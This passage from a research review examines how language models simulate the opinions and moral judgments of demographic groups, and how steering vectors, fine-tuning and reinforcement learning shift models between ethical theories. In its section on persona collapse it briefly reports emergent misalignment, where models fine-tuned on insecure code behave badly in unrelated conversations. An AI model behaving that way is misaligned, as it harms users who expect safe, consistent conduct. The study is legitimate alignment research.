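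Next, the researchers sharpen the model's answer probabilities so that the same person nearly always gives the same answer. They raise each probability to the power of 1/0.15 and rescale the results to add up to 1, which turns a split of 60% to 40% into about 94% to 6%. Finally, they adjust the answers so that the totals for the whole population and for each party match published survey results. The adjustment keeps people in the same order on each question, from least to most in favour of the policy.

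To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues set them all to 90% of the human level of stability. Their method then had the lowest error in the correlations between questions for each of two open models on each of three surveys. With Qwen on the survey with the ten-day follow-up, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Adding irrelevant traits, such as hobbies and daily routines, didn't produce the gain, so longer prompts weren't the cause.

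The researchers couldn't sharpen GPT-6.1 Sol's answer probabilities because the model doesn't provide them. With this model, their method did better than the alternatives when they adjusted the answers only to the population's totals, but worse when they adjusted them to each party's totals.

Dynamic Moral Profiling lacks this stability. It draws new values for every dilemma, so each set of 32 answers comes from different imaginary people. In a version of Bang and colleagues' method for ethics, a simulated utilitarian might be stricter about promises than most utilitarians, and she would be just as strict whether she had promised to help a neighbour or a cousin. Nobody has shown that this would work, since all three surveys concern American politics, where party membership predicts opinion unusually well. The final adjustment would also require survey results from real utilitarians. It makes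 each group's totals correct by design, so the totals could no longer show how well the model predicts utilitarians' answers without it.

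## Which population groups models represent worst

In the best-known early test, the groups that language models matched worst included older, widowed and very religious Americans. Newer research on Dutch households found little difference by age and the largest errors for people who gave unusual answers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general opinion surveys, which cover politics, science and daily life more than questions of right and wrong. The main exception is research based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.

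A model's default answers, given without any description of a person, may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. If the prompt does describe a group, the model may make its members too alike or exaggerate its differences from other groups. A model can also get a group's overall answers right and still be wrong about members who don't fit the stereotype, such as a churchgoer who thinks promises matter only because of their effects.

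### Older, widowed and religious Americans

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It has 1,498 questions on subjects from abortion to automation, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date.

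For each question, they read off the probability the model gave to each answer option, leaving out refusals. They then turned the Wasserstein distance between the model's shares and a group's into a score:

score = average over all questions of 1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.73. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, although it uses no information about the group.

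By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All nine models had low scores for people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

These groups overlap, because most widowed people are old and older Americans tend to go to church more. The low scores may have fewer separate causes than there are groups. Comparing widowed people with married people of the same age would show whether widowhood itself affects the scores.

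### Conservatives and liberals

Santurkar and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to continue text from the internet, with models trained further on people's preferences. The table gives scores for one OpenAI model of each kind.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (preference-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
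| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The preference-trained model matched every group worse than the base model did. It appears to lean liberal because its score was 0.111 lower than the base model's for very conservative people but only 0.053 lower for liberals.

Much of the drop probably reflects overconfidence. The preference-trained model typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability, which lowers its score for any group whose members disagree. Ada, a small and weak base model, scored highest for every income and ideological group, perhaps because it spread probability roughly evenly across the options. The answers from text-davinci-003 were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates, but the model understated disagreement within that group.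 It expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, far more than real Democrats did.

The models' political lean also varied by topic. Two of OpenAI's preference-trained models were liberal overall but closer to conservatives on religion. Across the nine models, the group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39% to 62% of topics. A model's views on taxes are therefore a poor guide to which group's sexual ethics it will reflect.

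On 500 contentious questions, telling the models which group to imitate moved most models' answers slightly closer to those of most of the 22 groups tested. But the improvement was roughly equal across groups, so the models still represented the same groups worst.

### Age and topic in a Dutch survey

Later research has tested whether models can predict what particular people will say. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a panel that repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households about health, work, politics, religion and other subjects. For each of two tests, the researchers selected 500 people, gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 descriptions of them based on information from before 2023, and had the models predict their later answers.

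On the panel's regular surveys, GPT 5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no information about the person. It matched 50.7% when given 34 background facts, such as age and household type, and 53.1% when also given a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers.

Accuracy hardly varied by age, gender or household type. On average, a group's accuracy differed from the overall figure by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points on the regular surveys and by about 1 to 1.4 points on one-off surveys. People over 65 made up almost a third of each sample, so the result for them is based on many respondents.

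This is compatible with OpinionQA's low scores for older Americans, which came from default answers. A model may answer like a young graduate by default and still predict an older person fairly well from her past answers. However, Jia and colleagues chose the people in each demographic group who had answered the most questions, and older people who rarely complete surveys might be harder to predict.

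Accuracy depended more on topic than on age. The predicted shares of answers were closest to the real ones on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and furthest off on social integration, leisure and personality. The researchers suggest that marital status and long-held values show up in a person's records, while feeling lonely or enjoying parties depends on experiences that the records leave out. They didn't compare accuracy for believers and non-believers, so the better results on questions about religion don't show how well the predictions fit religious people.

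They also checked whether the predicted answers sorted people into the same clusters as their real answers. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means agreement no better than chance, some versions reached 0.6 to 0.7 for family and household, 0.3 to 0.4 for work and schooling, and 0.15 to 0.25 for housing. Elsewhere the paper describes agreement as near zero on every topic, so these figures need confirmation.

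### Countries and languages

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys, mostly about politics and society but some about morality. The researchers gave it to one Anthropic model and scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence.

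By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from theirs. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

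Asking a model how someone from a particular country would respond made its answers more similar, on average, to those of people in that country. But this approach clearly failed on the moral question of whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable.

| Source of the answers | "Morally unacceptable" | "Morally acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Russians | about 31% | 42.1% |
| The model, by default | 0.8% | not reported |
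| The model, asked how a Russian would answer | 73.9% | 0.5% |

By default, the model answered "depends on the situation" 67.3% of the time. Mentioning Russia replaced this noncommittal answer with a stereotype, which the model justified by appealing to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Yet Americans called such sex unacceptable about as often as Russians did. With or without the mention of Russia, more than 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the real ones.

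Translating the questions didn't have the same effect as naming a country. When Durmus and colleagues translated them into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of people who speak these languages. For moral dilemmas, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model shares the preferences of people who speak the language of the prompt, because it learned from their texts. It calls a model consistent if its preferences are the same in every language. Such a model can't accurately represent two populations that disagree. Language is also a weak clue to a user's views, since someone who writes in Turkish may live in Germany.

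More recent models can also exaggerate national differences, as Chae and colleagues found with prompts that named only a country.

### Moral dilemmas and combinations of traits

On the Moral Machine website, millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident. Some also reported their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Because the participants were volunteers, they may not represent their countries well.

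In Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), language models faced the same kind of dilemmas without a persona. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) notes that those models differed from people and from one another. It then adds personas, describing a person to the model by age, gender, culture, religion, political orientation, income and education, to allow a test of whether the model's answers change with these traits as people's do.

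In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) asked a harder version of this question about groups defined by combinations of up to four traits, such as religious women with degrees or secular men on low incomes. They found pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in the human data and had models answer as each group. If a model captured these disagreements, the pairs furthest apart in the human data would also be furthest apart in the simulation, and the correlation between the two sets of distances would be close to 1.

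| Model | OpinionQA (general opinions) | Moral Machine (moral dilemmas) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-72B, base | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | −0.26 | −0.30 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.30, the real distances account for only 9% of the variation in the simulated ones. Every model did worse on the moral dilemmas than on general opinions, and the larger models did worse than the small ones.

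A low correlation doesn't by itself support Bhattacharyya and colleagues' conclusion that models often give similar answers for groups that strongly disagree. Suppose three pairs of groups differ by 30, 40 and 50 percentage points, and a model's answers for them differ by 50, 40 and 30. The correlation is −1, but the average distance is correct. The correlations do show that the models ranked the pairs poorly by how much they disagree. Choosing only pairs with strong disagreement also lowers the correlation, because it removes the easy comparison with groups that nearly agree.

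Models' answers tended to fit people best on general opinions when the combination of traits included education, and on the moral dilemmas when it included gender. Political identity and income often made the fit worse when combined with other traits. One exception was a version of Qwen that did well with gender and politics together, though it did badly with politics and religion. A researcher therefore can't test each trait separately and assume the results will hold for a person who has several of them.

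### Flattening and exaggeration

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, studied flattening with four models and 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. They argue that models misportray groups as well as flatten them. They also warn that naming an identity in a prompt can essentialise that identity, treating it as if it determined what a person thinks. The paper is about replacing human participants in research generally and does not focus on moral judgment.

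The Dutch results fit this. On the regular surveys, the predicted answers had less than 70% of the variance of the real ones. Some loss of variance is expected when a model gives its single best guess for each person, as happened with the simulated philosophers, but it still matters to anyone who wants to know how much people disagree.

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) measured exaggeration using surveys of 863 Americans and 708 South Koreans about false claims on health, climate and politics. The claims were factual rather than moral. Respondents said how much they believed each claim and whether they would share it. The models received profiles of the same people, including their demographics, political leaning, trust in science and the people they talked to.

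The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers, but 58% to 87% of the variation in the simulated ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the models received only the profiles, while people's answers also depend on things the profiles omit. Choi and colleagues also averaged several models' answers before this analysis, which reduces random variation. If a simulation gave each person the correct average answer for people with the same profile, the profiles would explain 100% of the variation in the simulated answers.

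That can't explain which traits the models relied on. The simulated answers depended mainly on attitudes and behaviour, such as trust in science and social media use. Removing the information about people's social contacts considerably changed how well the profiles predicted the real answers, but made almost no difference for the simulated ones. A model simulating churchgoers might similarly give too much weight to attendance and too little to the friends and relatives a person discusses moral problems with.

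### People who don't fit the stereotype

Jia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on people with unusual views. They gave each person a rarity score, which is the share of the sample that answered differently, averaged across questions. Someone who agreed with 80% of the sample on one question and 40% on another would score 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. They then divided people into five levels of rarity and questions into five levels of disagreement.

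The best version for one-off surveys scored about 0.75 out of 1 for people with common answers on questions where most people agreed. Accuracy was lower for people with less common answers and on more divisive questions. Demographic traits affected accuracy much less.

Some of this error is unavoidable. The best guess from a profile is the most common answer among people with that profile, so even a perfect forecaster would do worst with people who give rare answers. A chatbot that guesses a user's values from her profile will make the same mistakes.

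Moral pluralists may not belong among these hard cases. A pluralist who would keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good, but break it to prevent a disaster, probably gives the common answer both times. Strict utilitarians are rarer, judging by the public's scores on the Oxford scale. If the Dutch pattern holds for moral questions, a model given only someone's age and job should predict a strict utilitarian's answers less accurately than a typical pluralist's. Pluralists could still be hard to predict at moderate stakes, where they disagree with one another. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted people by ethical theory, so their data don't test this.

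Religious people are too large and varied a group to count as unusual. OpinionQA's low scores for frequent worshippers are for models' default answers, so they don't show whether a model told that a user attends church every week would describe her views accurately or exaggerate her piety.

People with mixed politics are a more likely example. Someone who opposes abortion and wants higher taxes on the rich doesn't fit either American party's stereotype, and the simulated voters in Bang and colleagues' research followed party lines far too closely. On moral dilemmas, the nearest evidence is that one Qwen model did badly when a description combined politics with religion. But that result pools all such combinations, so it doesn't show whether the model did worse on religious liberals than on religious conservatives, which a test of mixed respondents would need to measure.

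### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models represent some groups badly, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned mostly from English, which could explain why its default answers resembled those of Americans and Canadians. In OpinionQA, base models from two companies best matched the opinions of mostly the same groups, including moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this happened because the models learned from similar internet writers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them by changing the training text.

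Choi and colleagues searched open collections of training text with a tool called OLMoTrace and found 187 passages connecting misinformation with traits in their profiles. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared often, and the models gave too much weight to traits of this kind. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training text, so those models may have learned from different passages.

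Preference training may also contribute. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's preference-trained models resembled the workers who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project. Those workers were mostly young, many had degrees, and almost none were over 65. But base models, which lack this training, also matched older people badly, so the raters can't be the whole explanation. Durmus and colleagues tested this by varying how much preference training their model received, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled.

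Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes personas more alike inside the model. They measured the distance between the activity patterns that different personas produced, first with personas defined only by age and gender, then with education, decision-making style and background added.

| Model | Distance with age and gender | Distance with all five traits |
|---|---|---|
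| Qwen-72B, base | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | 14.2 | 6.4 |

The distances fell by more than half in the tuned models and by about a third in the base models. But the tuned models started with much larger distances, and with the full descriptions their personas were about as distinct as those of the base models. Tuning also made almost no difference to Llama in the comparison with human disagreement. These results are weak evidence that tuning causes the problem.

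A third explanation is that outsiders write much of the text about a group. Foreigners may write about what Russians believe, and younger people about what it is like to be old. Wang and colleagues connect their argument with standpoint epistemology, the idea that people's social position affects what they know. Outsiders may repeat a group's best-known features and miss its internal disagreements. The model's reasoning about Russian family values reads like an outsider's account, but one answer can't show where the model learned it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking foreigners to guess how Russians would answer and checking whether the model makes the same errors.

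The labels in prompts may also contain too little information. "Dutch woman, 67" leaves nearly all of her opinions open, so a model has to rely on generalisations. The Dutch results partly support this explanation. For GPT 5.4, the Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and real answer shares was 0.530 with no information about people, 0.375 with background facts, and 0.306 with a profile and relevant past answers. But compared with background facts, the profile and past answers raised the share of individual answers it matched by only 2.4 percentage points.

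A longer persona description doesn't help unless it adds relevant information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expanded ten personas by roughly a thousand words each without changing their basic traits. On a measure of agreement with people's moral reasoning, the best persona's score fell from 0.82 to 0.78 and the worst stayed at 0.43. A model probably needs evidence of how the person has judged similar cases, which more detail about her job and hobbies doesn't provide.

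### Groups that are badly measured

Sampling noise can also make a model look worse for a small group than for a large one. Suppose half of all Mormons and half of all people over 65 approve of some act, and a model correctly predicts 50% for both. If a poll reaches 75 Mormons and 1,200 people over 65, chance alone will make the model appear to miss by an average of about 4.6 percentage points for Mormons and 1.2 points for the older group.

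Noise of this size matters less when a model makes large errors. With 75 respondents, a true error of 30 points would still be measured as 30 on average, while a true error of 5 would be measured as about 6. Small samples therefore can't explain most of the misalignment that Santurkar and colleagues found in early models, but they will become a bigger problem as models improve.

The problem grows quickly when researchers combine traits. Four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three political orientations give 72 subgroups. A poll of 1,440 people would average 20 per subgroup, and some subgroups would have far fewer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can record everyone's traits without including enough people with each combination to estimate their views. Accurate results for older people and for women don't guarantee accurate results for older women.

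Sampling error also makes small subgroups appear to disagree with one another more than they actually do. If two groups are both evenly split on every question, samples of 20 from each will differ by about 12.6 percentage points on average, while samples of 500 will differ by about 2.5. Choosing the pairs with the greatest observed disagreement, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did, can therefore favour the pairs with the fewest respondents. A model's simulated answers don't depend on how many people a survey reached, so sampling error would weaken the correlation even if the model were accurate.

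Researchers can estimate this noise by randomly splitting a group in half and comparing the halves. Any difference between them must come from chance, so an error no larger than that shouldn't count against a model. Survey weights can also make results less precise. If 50 of a group's 100 respondents count three times as much as the others, to correct for people the survey missed, the result is only as precise as one from 80 equally weighted people. Wu and Bodhwani add that apparent differences between countries can come from translation or from how the survey was carried out.

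They suggest partial pooling for sparse groups, which moves a small group's estimate towards the average of a larger group that includes it. If 14 of 20 older religious women approve of breaking a promise, compared with 50% of all older women, the pooled estimate might be 58% instead of 70%. This usually reduces random error, but it assumes the small group resembles the larger one. If these women do hold unusual views, pooling will hide some of the difference, and a model that makes their views too close to the average will score higher than it should.

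## Training and steering models to separate ethical views

Researchers can get evidence about whether models hold distinct ethical views by trying to shift a model towards one of them. Some edit the model's internal activity, and others train it further. If the change is meant to make the model more utilitarian, its answers should become more utilitarian and less Kantian. If they become both more utilitarian and more Kantian, the change has only made the model moralise more. Other researchers have the more practical aim of training models to predict the judgments of people with different values.

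### Steering vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model writes. To build one for utilitarianism, they can give the model a dilemma with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and then the same dilemma with an instruction to reason as a utilitarian. They subtract the first set of activations from the second and average the differences over many dilemmas. If the average is v, steering replaces the activations h with

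h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt itself doesn't mention utilitarianism.

Researchers usually compare a steered model with the unsteered model and with one steered by random vectors. These comparisons can't separate two differences between the instructions used to build the vector, since the second instruction asks for an ethical theory and for utilitarianism in particular. A vector that captured only the request for a theory would make answers more philosophical and easily beat random vectors, and a Kantian vector would do the same.

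### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors using dilemmas from MoReBench and a second benchmark. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, and used each theory's vector as the control for the other's. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far the answer applied each theory.

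Suppose the utilitarian vector raises an answer's utilitarian score from 0.30 to 0.45. That looks like a success. But if the Kantian vector raises the same score to 0.44, only 0.01 of the gain has anything to do with utilitarianism in particular. Xu and Sun call this last difference specificity:

specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

They averaged it over the two theories and decided in advance that anything below 1/12, or about 0.083, was too small to be useful.

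All 18 combinations of model, strength and method of building the vectors fell below this threshold, and the highest upper confidence bound was only about 0.05. Prompt instructions produced differences of 0.74 to 0.98. At the higher strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% of pairs for Llama, 8% for OLMo and 31% for Qwen, so no scoring method could have distinguished those answers.

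Part of this result reflects weak steering. The vectors in the main test were at most half their natural size, where natural size is the average change that the instruction itself makes to the activations. In Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as what the model wrote without steering. However, the result mostly held at the natural size and at twice that size. Two pairs of vectors, both in the same model, reached the threshold, one of them only at a strength that made the answers worse. Even in these pairs, the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, though by less than the Kantian vector did.

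The vectors' directions help explain this. Xu and Sun wrote the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian vector as s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that separates them. The separating part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of telling a model to apply an ethical framework without naming one, and vectors for three other theories had much the same component. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones shared less and passed the test in all three models at twice their natural size, so steering can separate some opposites.

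The models' answers changed correctly when the prompt named a theory, so they can tell the theories apart and have more than a general tendency to moralise. However, comparing one theory with a neutral instruction failed to capture that theory. Adding the separating direction alone, at higher strengths, recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting without serious loss of quality, while a random direction recovered at most 12.5%.

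Xu and Sun tested small models on 32 dilemmas. A second scoring model gave the same classifications, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's (0.22 to 0.34). They scored the reasons in each answer rather than the verdict, so their results don't show whether steering would change what a model tells the woman to do on Saturday.

### Control over the named theory

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much finer control. The user chooses weights, such as 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological, and the model's answers should match them. The method has five steps:

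1. Find attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, whose activity predicts the right answers to both utilitarian and deontological questions.
2. In the same layers, find later units that favour one theory but not the other.
3. Block the signal from the shared heads to the units for the unwanted theory.
4. Compare the activations under the two kinds of blocking and extract a utilitarian and a deontological direction.
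5. As the model writes, make the smallest change to its activations that gives the two directions the chosen balance.

For the last step, the activations' score on the deontological direction minus their score on the utilitarian direction must equal ln(w_D / w_U), where w_D and w_U are the deontological and utilitarian weights. The two scores must therefore be equal when the weights are equal, and the utilitarian score must be 1.39 higher when the weights are 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological.

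On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, Llama 2 gave utilitarian answers 82.7% of the time when the target was 80%, 51.1% when it was 50%, and 16.8% when it was 20%. Another model, Vicuna, was less accurate, giving utilitarian answers 93.7% of the time when the target was 80%.

These percentages measure which theory the model names. The answers begin with "From a", and Yuan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the next token would begin "utilitarianism" or "deontology". Their method partly targets those words, because step 2 selects units by how closely they align with each word's first token. A model could therefore name the right theory and then give general moral reasons.

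People checked 100 answers each from Llama 2 and Vicuna and judged that the reasons fitted the named theory in 81% and 85% of cases, respectively. So the labels are informative about the reasons, but nobody repeated the check with the labels swapped. "She should keep her word because others rely on her" could pass as either utilitarian or deontological, and if many of the reasons were like this, 81% would be weaker evidence that the model gives different reasons for different theories.

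Blocking alone also had mixed results. When Yuan and colleagues blocked deontology, the average probability of the utilitarian label rose from 62.5% to 83.5% in Llama 2 and from 58.1% to 89.1% in a third model, Yi. In Vicuna, it fell from 80.9% to 61.0%, the opposite of the intended effect.

The two papers' results are compatible because their methods differ. Xu and Sun build their main vectors by comparing a theory with a neutral instruction, while Yuan and colleagues compare the theories with each other and edit several layers of older models. Xu and Sun also tried a vector built by comparing the theories directly. Applied at a single layer and at its natural size, it recovered only about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector did.

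The papers also agree that instructions work when they ask a model to follow one theory alone. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, prompts asking for 100% utilitarian or 100% deontological answers produced almost exactly that. Prompts failed at intermediate weights, where Llama 2 gave 99% for a target of 80% and 3% for a target of 30%. It is still unclear whether the more elaborate method changes a model's reasons as well as its labels. Researchers could test this by scoring the model's answers for both theories, as Xu and Sun did.

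### Models trained on different theories

Further training can change much more of a model than a steering vector does. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that followed instructions but had no safety training. They wrote four sets of principles, for a consequentialist, a Kantian deontologist, a virtuous agent and an agent subordinate to humans. For each set, another model revised replies to harmful requests so that they fit the principles. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the Mistral model for each set, using 500 of the revised replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

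All four copies became much safer, giving harmful answers to 4% to 16% of test requests, compared with 92% for the original. Learning to be good in general could explain this, so Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they would make various statements about ethics. The researchers repeated the experiment with narrower training, in which all 500 safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. The table shows how often the models' answers supported each theory.

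| Training | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61% | 63% | 93% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82% | 13% | 72% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% | 76% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75% | 56% | 86% |
| Deontological, broad | 16% | 63% | 80% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% | 89% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60% | 94% | 96% |
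| Virtuous, broad | 59% | 69% | 90% |

About half the statements go against the theory they test, so a model that agreed with everything would score about 50%. The original model scores not far above that on utilitarianism and deontology, and shows no preference between the two. The two broadly trained models, by contrast, differ by 66 points on utilitarian statements and 50 on deontological ones, far more than chance would produce with 100 statements per theory.

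Unexpectedly, the broad deontological training mainly taught the model to reject utilitarianism. It cut the model's support for utilitarianism from 61% to 16% and left its support for deontology at 63%. Narrow training on illegal acts instead raised support for deontology to 94% and left support for utilitarianism almost unchanged. Support for virtue ethics was high nearly everywhere, perhaps because few moral outlooks reject courage or honesty.

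These results are better evidence of distinct views than the steering vectors are, but they only show which beliefs a model professes. The training replies used each theory's vocabulary, such as "inviolable" duties, and the questionnaire's statements used similar language. A model could learn to endorse such statements without being able to work out whether the woman may break her promise. The questionnaire would also be a poor test for pluralists, because someone like Ross would support parts of several theories and might score much like the original model.

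### Persona collapse

Narrow training can also make a model worse at keeping different characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared models trained to write insecure code with the original models and with copies trained on secure code. Training on insecure code tends to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

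Each model answered the 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. It rated each item from 0 to 5 and gave the number before any explanation. The researchers repeated every question 10 times at a low temperature, for 30,000 ratings per model, and calculated two measures:

- Susceptibility is how much the personas differ. For each item, the researchers average each persona's 10 ratings and take the standard deviation of these averages across the 100 personas. They then average over the 30 items.
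- Robustness is how stable each persona is. They take the standard deviation of the 10 repeated ratings for each persona and item, average these figures, and divide 1 by the result.

Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of its answers that were ratings of 0 or 5 from 19% to 73%, while training on secure code raised it to 48%. Across four model families, training on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 70% and reduced robustness by 75%. Training on secure code reduced robustness by 60%, so most of the lost robustness came from further training in general, not from the harmful content.

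After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's repeated ratings ranged over at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and item, compared with two after training on secure code and none for the original model. A persona whose answers vary this much, such as a tour guide who strongly disagrees with a statement on one run and nearly always agrees on the next, doesn't represent anyone's views more faithfully. A test that only measured whether personas differ would still count the rise in susceptibility as an improvement.

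On a personality questionnaire, the share of GPT-4o's ratings that were extreme again roughly doubled after training on insecure code, from 30% to 60%. It was 27% after training on secure code, so harmless training doesn't always push answers to the extremes. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

Costa and Vicente also examined activations in one Qwen model and found that the personas varied along fewer independent directions after insecure training, most clearly in the last layers. They trained only one model per condition. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't check whether the original personas were accurate. Their questionnaire would be useful for testing Del Pinal and colleagues' models, because a model trained as a utilitarian should still be able to answer as a Kantian when asked.

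### Learning to predict other people's judgments

Modular Pluralism (2024) was an early method for improving conditional answers. It connects a main model to a pool of smaller models that represent different communities. For steerable pluralism, it selects the smaller model that best reflects the requested perspective. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compared this method with training a single model to reason about perspectives.

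The experiments used two datasets, Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA. Value Kaleidoscope has 31,000 situations, each paired with one or more values, rights or duties, and the model had to classify each one as supporting the action, opposing it or potentially doing either. Keeping promises would presumably oppose the woman's driving for the food bank, while feeding the hungry would support it. For OpinionQA, the model had to predict the most common answer in a given American demographic group.

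The most successful method tested was reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism with Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | not comparable |
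| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on answers only | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on answers only | 78.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 70.2% |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on the datasets, and reinforcement learning added 0.8 to 4.6 points. Modular Pluralism has the advantage of needing no labelled examples from a new dataset, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

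None of the test situations or questions appeared in training, so the gains extend to new questions. But the demographic groups were the same, and the researchers didn't report results for groups left out of training. The 9,000 question-group pairs in the OpinionQA test come from only about 150 questions, each paired with about 60 groups, so Qwen's gain of 0.8 points could easily depend on which questions were chosen.

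The labels limit what either test can show. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025), who introduced the Value Kaleidoscope data, lists a GPT-4 prompt for the data's values, rights and duties. A high score on this data therefore partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. The OpinionQA test counts only the most common answer as correct, so it ignores disagreement within a group.

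Llama's answers improved after reinforcement learning, but its reasoning did not become clearer. When another model saw only Llama's reasoning on OpinionQA, it could recover the final answer 79.1% of the time before the training and 70.3% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute such mismatches to reasoning that considers several viewpoints. That may be part of the explanation, but in one of their examples the model contradicts itself by reasoning that autonomy supports diverting a trolley, with some reservations, and then answering that autonomy opposes it.

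### Matching replies to a moral profile

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents few-shot comparative regression, a method for steering a model without training it. The method describes a person by a profile of up to six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, each with a target from 0 to 1. The model receives five similar scenarios with known scores, then scores all the candidate replies on each concern. A separate calculation picks the reply whose scores are closest to the profile.

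Suppose a reply telling the woman to help her neighbour scores 0.6 for care and 0.9 for loyalty, and one telling her to drive scores 0.9 and 0.3. For a profile with a target of 1 on both, the distances are

- help: √(0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.41
- drive: √(0.1² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.71

so the method chooses "help". If the profile includes only care, the distances are 0.4 and 0.1, and it chooses "drive". A target of 0 for loyalty would mean something else, because in these data a score of 0 belongs to replies that go against loyalty. Someone who gives loyalty no weight should leave it out.

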